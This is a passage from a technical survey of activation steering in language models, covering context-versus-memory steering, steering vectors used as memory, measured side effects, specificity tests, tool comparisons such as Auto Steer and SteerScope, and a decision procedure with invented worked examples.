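The effects of the two swaps added up to 68% of the gap between confident and doubtful prompts on Qwen, 56% on Llama 3.1 8B and 30% on OLMo 2 7B. Swaps along random directions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the models use the direction when choosing a source. However, a complete reversal would total 200%, so the average swap reproduced only 15% to 34% of the gap, which leaves most of the choice unexplained.

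The direction also transferred poorly to other subjects. A direction learned from colours closed 9% of the gap on questions about what objects are made of, compared with 57% for one learned from materials.

Lou and colleagues had mixed results when they applied a vector from NQ-Swap to other datasets. It raised the share of answers that followed the context from 30.0% to 53.3% on MemoTrap, where models must give familiar phrases an unfamiliar ending, but only from 60.0% to 60.7% on CounterFact, a set of altered facts. In code generation, *That's Deprecated!* (2025) found that success depended on the task and on which source the researchers steered towards. A vector that works on one kind of document therefore needs testing on others.

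### When the context is irrelevant or wrong

Constantly steering a model towards its context can do harm when the context does not answer the question. For example, if the context includes "The capital of France is Lyon" and a user asks for the capital of Spain, the model might answer Lyon.

Zhao and Wu (2026), in *TASK Memory*, measured this kind of error by placing a note in the prompt and asking about either its subject or a different one. The table shows their results for Qwen3 8B on CounterFact:

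| Method | Uses the note when relevant | Gives the note's answer to another question |
|---|---|---|
| Note in the prompt | 88.2% | 39.2% |
| Note and constant push | 88.2% | 43.5% |
| Note and a decision for each query | 96.7% | 7.5% |

The last method trains two steering vectors for each note. One makes the model adopt the note's answer, and the other makes it answer as if the note were absent. Before the model answers, the program checks whether the model's activations for the question match the note's subject closely enough, then adds the corresponding vector.

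Most of the benefit comes from this check. When Zhao and Wu replaced each note's own vectors with averages over 300 notes, a combined score for using and ignoring notes correctly fell only from 0.919 to 0.909, compared with 0.811 without steering.

The check can fail when a question depends on the note only indirectly. For example, "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" depends on the note about France but doesn't mention France. Using both vectors lowered accuracy on such questions from 69.0% to 62.2%, so the researchers use only the first vector for them.

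The check also doesn't establish whether a note is true. Zhao and Wu warn that their method also makes models adopt wrong notes more reliably. ContextFocus has the same weakness. When a passage called Irish the official language of France, unsteered Llama pointed out the error, but the steered model repeated the claim without comment. Someone who steers a model towards its documents therefore has to check that the documents are reliable.

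Documents can also contradict one another, and steering the model towards the context in general doesn't determine which document it should follow. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) addresses one part of this problem by steering the model to use evidence evenly, wherever it appears in the prompt. Steering every token improved accuracy most but made the reasoning slightly less faithful to the evidence.

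### Facts stored only as steering vectors

All these methods leave the document in the prompt. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) tested whether a steering vector could replace the text. For example, when a user says "My dog's name is Pepper", the program stores the resulting change in the model's activations, then adds it back in a later conversation on a similar subject.

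Jumle tested 12 facts on two Qwen3.5 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models used a stored fact correctly in a coherent reply at most 15% of the time, compared with 96% and 98% when the fact was in the prompt. Stronger steering made them mention the fact more often, but mostly in loops such as "I Pepper Pepper Pepper".

Jumle's explanation is that attention retrieves a fact differently for each question. With the sentence in the prompt, the model can use "Pepper" where the reply needs the dog's name and ignore it elsewhere. The stored vector is a fixed average of the sentence's effects, so it pushes towards "Pepper" at every token. The vector did not help the models answer yes-or-no questions about the facts either.

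General preferences survived somewhat better, but only over a narrow range of steering strengths and with the right contrasting statements. When Jumle stored "I can't stand jazz music" by subtracting the activations for similar statements about other genres, the vector mainly represented jazz, and the larger model recommended Miles Davis. Subtracting the activations for "I'm a huge jazz fan" preserved the dislike. Jumle tested only eight dislikes, but the reversal appeared in both models.

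### Why a faithful summary is harder

Choosing a document's answer over a remembered one is a single decision between two known options, while a summary contains many claims that all have to be right. If each claim in a ten-claim summary had an independent 95% chance of being faithful, about 60% of summaries would contain no errors. A faithful summary also has to include the main facts and keep the source's degree of certainty. Tests that look for one expected answer do not measure either of these.

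Many errors in steered summaries don't come from a conflict between context and memory. One steered model wrote that Finnair "was praised", but it probably had not memorised any such praise, so a vector that favours context over memory might not have prevented the error.

Even in question answering, steering helps much less when the documents aren't designed to contradict what the model learned in training. Lou and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 62.0% to 82.0% on RGB, where the documents contain false answers that the model is supposed to follow. On CRAG, which uses ordinary web pages that may be long, outdated or only partly relevant, the score rose only from 23.7% to 25.8%.

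Anand and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only question answering and that errors in longer texts are more varied and harder to measure. Adding a context vector to sentiment steering might reduce unsupported claims in summaries, but it would also move the activations further, which could damage the text in other ways.

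## Checking for other changes and choosing between steering and prompting

A steered model can write fluent, faithful text and still have changed in other ways. Most of these changes are cheap to test for, and the task determines which of them matter:

| Ability or behaviour | Example of a test | When it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | The model answers from memory |
| Reasoning | GSM8K, with written working | The output depends on sums or inferences |
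| Instruction following | IFEval | The output must fit a length or format |
| Refusals | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound harmful | Members of the public use the model |
| Unrelated behaviours | Ratings of flattery, detail or political slant | Nobody edits the output |

Tests with fixed answer options can miss side effects of steering. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours. For each behaviour, Raj looked for the strength that had the largest effect while lowering accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points on any of three such tests, including MMLU. The chosen settings still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, where the model writes out its working, by 10.2 points on average. They also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6%. The GSM8K figure is rough, because Raj used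 only 64 questions and 14 of the 56 individual results showed a clear drop.

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models to change their harmfulness, bias or hallucinations, and measured the effects on a wider range of behaviours using 17 datasets. Scores on multiple-choice reasoning questions changed by less than 2%. Flattery and other social behaviours changed most, along with moral and political judgements. In some settings, steering models to stop contradicting the text in the prompt made Gemma 2 2B's political answers more left-leaning and Llama 3.1 8B's more right-leaning.

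To summarise such changes, Siu and colleagues square the change on each dataset, average the squares and take the square root. If four scores change by 6, −8, 0 and 0 points, the result is √(100 / 4) = 5. A plain average would be −0.5, because the rise and the fall mostly cancel out.

### Forecasting side effects

Nobody can test every behaviour, so it would help to know in advance which ones to check. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affects others, using 67 behaviours and three models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B). Steering worked reliably for 47 to 52 of the behaviours, depending on the model. For each of these, they generated text at five steering strengths within the range where the text stayed coherent. An LLM judge then rated every output on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4.

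Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median side effect changed the rating by 0.20 to 0.25 points across the range of steering strengths. Steering tended to make answers either more elaborate or more terse, and this pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Someone with time for only one extra check could therefore look at how much the steered model explains.

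Comparing steering vectors is a common but unreliable way to guess at side effects. The assumption is that if the vectors for two behaviours point in similar directions, steering towards one will increase the other, but even the best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that the similarity score is the same whichever behaviour is steered, while the side effects often differ. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

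Ong and colleagues' forecast needs only unsteered text:

1. Have the model answer ordinary prompts. Record its activations at the steering layer and at a layer four or five layers later.
2. For each behaviour, train a linear probe r that predicts the judge's rating from the later activation.
3. Fit a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
4. For a steering vector v, compute (Wv) · r. A positive result forecasts more of the behaviour and a negative one less.

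Suppose activations have two numbers, and the vectors for thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0, so it forecasts that steering toward either behaviour won't affect the other. If W turns the thoroughness vector into (0.8, 0.6) and the probe for uncertainty is (0.5, 1), the forecast effect of steering toward thoroughness on disclosing uncertainty is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, an increase. If W turns the uncertainty vector into (−0.6, 0.8) and the probe for thoroughness is (1, 0.2), the forecast effect of steering toward disclosing uncertainty on thoroughness is −0.6 + 0.16 = −0.44, a decrease. The two forecasts can have opposite signs because the method represents the steered behaviour by a vector and the affected one by a probe.

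For the 10% of side effects it forecast to be largest, the method predicted the direction correctly in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less useful for predicting size, which depends mostly on how easily the affected behaviour changes under any steering. For new steering vectors, its ranking of side effects correlated with the measured ranking at 0.35 to 0.39 on average, while two halves of the measurements correlated with each other at 0.83 to 0.91. The forecast can help a user decide what to test first, but it is too inaccurate to replace the tests.

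### Three kinds of specificity

Steering is specific if it changes only the intended property. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- **General specificity:** unrelated abilities, such as fluency, knowledge and mathematics, stay the same.
- **Control specificity:** closely related behaviour that should not change stays the same.
- **Robust specificity:** the related behaviour also stays the same when the input is unusual or misleading.

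The researchers applied these tests to steering a model towards its source text. The intended change was to make the model follow a passage that contradicted its memory. The related behaviour was answering correctly from memory when there was no passage. For the robust test, they added a passage on a similar subject that did not answer the question. For example, they paired a question about who won a basketball championship in 1994 with a passage that named the 1996 winner.

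The table gives the share of expected answers before and after steering with a difference of means:

| Model | Passage contradicts memory | No passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% → 52% | 49% → 48% | 46% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% → 80% | 42% → 40% | 25% → 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52% → 62% | 32% → 27% | 22% → 4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55% → 69% | 18% → 20% | 14% → 1% |

With an irrelevant passage, three of the four steered models almost stopped giving the right answer. The other four steering methods in the study had the same problem, including one designed to protect related behaviour. Someone who tested only the first two situations would have missed this and concluded that the steering worked well.

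Steering that looks harmless can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, so refusals need testing even when the intended change is unrelated to safety.

### The Auto Steer test

Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire, turns a request such as "be funny" into a set of sparse autoencoder features to steer. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) compared Auto Steer with putting the same request in the prompt. They used 14 requests and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and had the models reason in writing before answering. An LLM judge gave each response two scores out of 5, one for how well it showed the requested behaviour and one for how coherent it was.

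| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No request | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
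| Llama 3.3 70B | Both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed the behaviour more than prompting did, but its accuracy was 20 percentage points lower on the smaller model and 13 points lower on the larger one. Accuracy fell most when the requested behaviour did not suit an exam question. On Llama 3.1 8B, it fell to 32% for humour and 33% for emotion, but only to 61% for concise answers.

These results don't establish that prompting gives the same control as steering without reducing accuracy. The prompt raised the behaviour rating by only 0.20 on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger one, so there was little change in behaviour that could have affected accuracy. The researchers also used Auto Steer only at its default strength, and a lower strength might have done much less harm. Responses without a properly marked answer counted as wrong, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect broken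 formatting. The test is best read as a reason to try several strengths before relying on the default.

### Comparing 23 methods with SteerScope

Yang and colleagues' study, introduced earlier, avoids the problem of a single strength by testing each adjustable method over a range. Their test suite, SteerScope, has 15 measures. One is concept expression, its version of steering accuracy, and eleven cover side effects:

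- **Writing:** fluency and relevance to the instruction.
- **Abilities:** knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and instruction following.
- **Safety and reliability:** common misconceptions, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

The other three measure how well steering works in other languages, how many training examples it needs and how much the choice of examples matters.

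The 23 methods include two kinds of prompting and two of fine-tuning. For prompting, either another language model writes an instruction for each concept, or the prompt is a fixed instruction to include the concept even if the answer makes no sense. The two kinds of fine-tuning are LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and full fine-tuning, which changes the model's own weights. The best steering method overall was A-PSR, a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's trained intervention that imitates a prompt at every layer.

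Yang and colleagues report these changes for English prompts and concepts that suit ordinary text. Each score runs from 0 to 2. Each method with an adjustable strength uses the strength that gave the best overall score for concept, relevance and fluency.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B: concept | Relevance | Fluency | Gemma 2 9B: concept | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a model | +0.96 | −0.11 | −0.01 | +1.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
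| Fixed prompt | +0.77 | −0.30 | −0.02 | +1.45 | −0.51 | +0.03 |
| Difference of means | +0.31 | −0.27 | −0.26 | +0.46 | −0.38 | −0.14 |
| A-PSR | +1.31 | −0.48 | −0.07 | +1.41 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| LoRA | +1.08 | −0.30 | −0.03 | +0.82 | −0.19 | −0.11 |
| Full fine-tuning | +1.17 | −0.68 | −0.10 | +0.86 | −0.53 | −0.21 |

The difference of means did worse than the model-written prompt on every measure in the table. A-PSR learned from the same instructions but expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompt, because its strength can go above the level that reproduces the prompt's effect. It also lost more relevance and fluency than the prompt did. Fine-tuning had no clear advantage over A-PSR, but its figures are less certain because the researchers ran full fine-tuning on only 20 concepts.

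Some loss of relevance is unavoidable in this task because the concepts often have nothing to do with the question, so a model has to digress to mention them. A change of tone need not make an answer less relevant.

### How the combined score depends on its weights

To compare methods on all eleven side effects, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the range of its measure and average the results. For example, if fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.7 on the two-point scale, MMLU accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, and a bias score improves by 0.03, the scaled losses are 0.10, 0.05 and −0.03, which average 0.04. Unlike Siu and colleagues' measure, this average allows an improvement to offset a loss.

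Across all 500 concepts, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Any steering method that raised concept expression more than the model-written prompt did also had larger combined side effects.

That comparison gives all eleven measures equal weight, which few users would choose. Suppose method A loses 0.02 on fluency and 0.20 on mathematics, and method B loses 0.10 and 0.04. With equal weights, the average loss is 0.11 for A and 0.07 for B, so B looks better. For a novelist who gives fluency 90% of the weight, the average loss is 0.038 for A and 0.094 for B, so A is better.

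Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions. They checked how often no other method, at any strength, had both higher concept expression and lower combined side effects than the prompt:

| Distribution of the weights | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| All combinations equally likely | 99.8% | 99.9% |
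| Mostly on a few measures | 88.6% | 92.1% |

The result does not depend on exactly equal weights, but it is less secure for someone who cares about only one or two measures. A user who needs a stronger effect than the prompt gives may also prefer a method with more side effects, even though that method does not beat the prompt by this definition.

### Other languages, less data and weak steering

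The researchers also took vectors and strengths chosen in English and used them with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They divided the average gain in the other languages by the gain in English, using the overall score for concept, relevance and fluency:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a model | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| A-PSR | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| LoRA | 0.92 | 0.94 |
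| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.88 |

On the smaller model, steering with the difference of means expressed concepts just as strongly in the other languages, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Checking steering accuracy alone would have missed this, so anyone who steers a model in several languages should test fluency and relevance in each one.

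A-PSR also needs more data than a prompt. With all 144 training examples per concept, it raised the overall score on Gemma 2 9B by 1.18, compared with 1.03 for the model-written prompt. In another test with 24 examples, A-PSR raised the score by 0.91, and the prompt raised it by 1.06. The tests used different settings, so the comparison is approximate, but a user with few examples has less reason to expect A-PSR to outperform a prompt.

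Yang and colleagues saw some gains under weak steering, such as slightly higher MMLU accuracy on Gemma 2 2B. They attribute these gains to links between particular concepts and abilities, so a user can't expect the same benefit from a different vector.

### Reasons to steer

Prompting is the better starting point. It needs no access to the model's activations, and the comparisons above found fewer side effects. Bas and Novak's multi-behaviour study also found a large gap in coherence in favour of prompting. There are still several good reasons to steer:

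Steering gives the user continuous control. Raising the steering strength slightly can make a text slightly gloomier without rewording the prompt. A prompt can ask for "a little" or "much" more gloom, but the size of the change depends on the model. In Yang and colleagues' tests, LoRA and full fine-tuning had no adjustable strength.

Steering can have a stronger effect than a good prompt, as A-PSR did, but the advantage depends on the prompt. Gemma 2 9B expressed concepts slightly more strongly with the blunt fixed prompt than with A-PSR at its chosen strength, though the prompt caused a much larger loss of relevance.

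Macocco and colleagues found that steering was better than prompting and fine-tuning at removing toxic language but worse at introducing concepts.

In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) compared prompting and steering on four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box. Steering worked better than prompting when the answer had to be in plain text. The researchers suggest this is because the models tend to box answers by default, which an instruction to use plain text has to overcome.

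Zhu and Zhu also found that steering only the last token of the prompt, or five tokens starting there, often kept much of the effect of steering every token and preserved more of the model's other abilities. This brief steering even influenced the format of answers that came after a long passage of reasoning.

Fine-tuning makes the most sense when every output will need the same property for a long time, a prompt doesn't produce it reliably, and there are enough good examples to train on. It is also an option when the model lacks knowledge the task requires, since a steering vector is unlikely to supply it. A fine-tuned model needs the same tests for side effects as a steered one.

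### A decision procedure

1. **Set limits before testing.** List what must not change, such as facts, fluency or format, and decide how much loss is acceptable.
2. **Try several prompts.** Measure the intended property and everything on the list. If one prompt meets the need within the limits, use it.
3. **If no prompt is good enough, add steering to the best one.** Braun and colleagues found that the combination needs less strength than steering alone. Include a strength of zero in the sweep, and try steering only the first few tokens.
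4. **Choose the strongest effect within the limits, then test it on new examples.** If it fails, use the prompt alone or start again with fresh test data.
5. **Consider fine-tuning** if neither approach works and the need is lasting.

To be cautious, Raj counts a setting as passing a limit only if the worse end of its 95% confidence interval is within that limit. For example, if steering lowers accuracy by 1 point, with an interval from a 2.5-point loss to a 0.5-point gain, the setting passes a 3-point limit but fails a 2-point one.

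Even with this rule, the test on new examples in step 4 is necessary. Raj's steering effects were almost the same on new data, but the loss of ability often exceeded the limit. With a 1-point limit, only 9 of 24 chosen settings still had a clear effect and stayed within the limit. With a 3-point limit, 40 of 55 did, and with a 5-point limit, 43 of 56. Very strict limits are hard to confirm because chance results on a few questions can decide whether a setting passes.

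**A summary that must be exact.** Suppose a hospital wants plain-language summaries of medical reports. It requires that the method add no contradictions of the source and omit no main finding. It tests three options on 100 reports, with these invented results:

| Option | Plain language | Summaries with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 40% | 2 |
| Request for plain language | 85% | 2 |
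| The same request with steering | 94% | 5 |

The hospital should ask for plain language in the prompt and not use steering. The difference between 2 contradictions with the prompt and 5 with steering could be chance, but the true rate with steering could also be about 11%. Nine more plain summaries in 100 are not worth that risk. The hospital can ask the model to rewrite any summaries that are still too technical. It also has to check the claims in every summary against the report, because the prompt alone still led to two contradictions.

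**A story that must be gloomy.** Suppose a writer uses an open model for short stories that have to stay gloomy to the end, but the model keeps adding hopeful endings. There is no source to misreport, and a loss of mathematical ability doesn't matter. The writer allows at most 2% of the stories to collapse and a fall in fluency of at most 0.2, and also requires the stories to follow the plot outline. These figures are invented too:

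| Option | Gloomy to the end | Collapsed stories | Fluency (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 62% | 0% | 1.9 |
| Prompt and strength 1 | 81% | 0% | 1.9 |
| Prompt and strength 2 | 93% | 1% | 1.8 |
| Prompt and strength 3 | 96% | 9% | 1.3 |

In this case, steering at a strength of 2 is worth using if the stories still follow their outlines and the result holds on new ones. The writer should also read several stories side by side, because a steering vector can make outputs more alike, and the tests in the table would not detect it if every story ended with the same scene.
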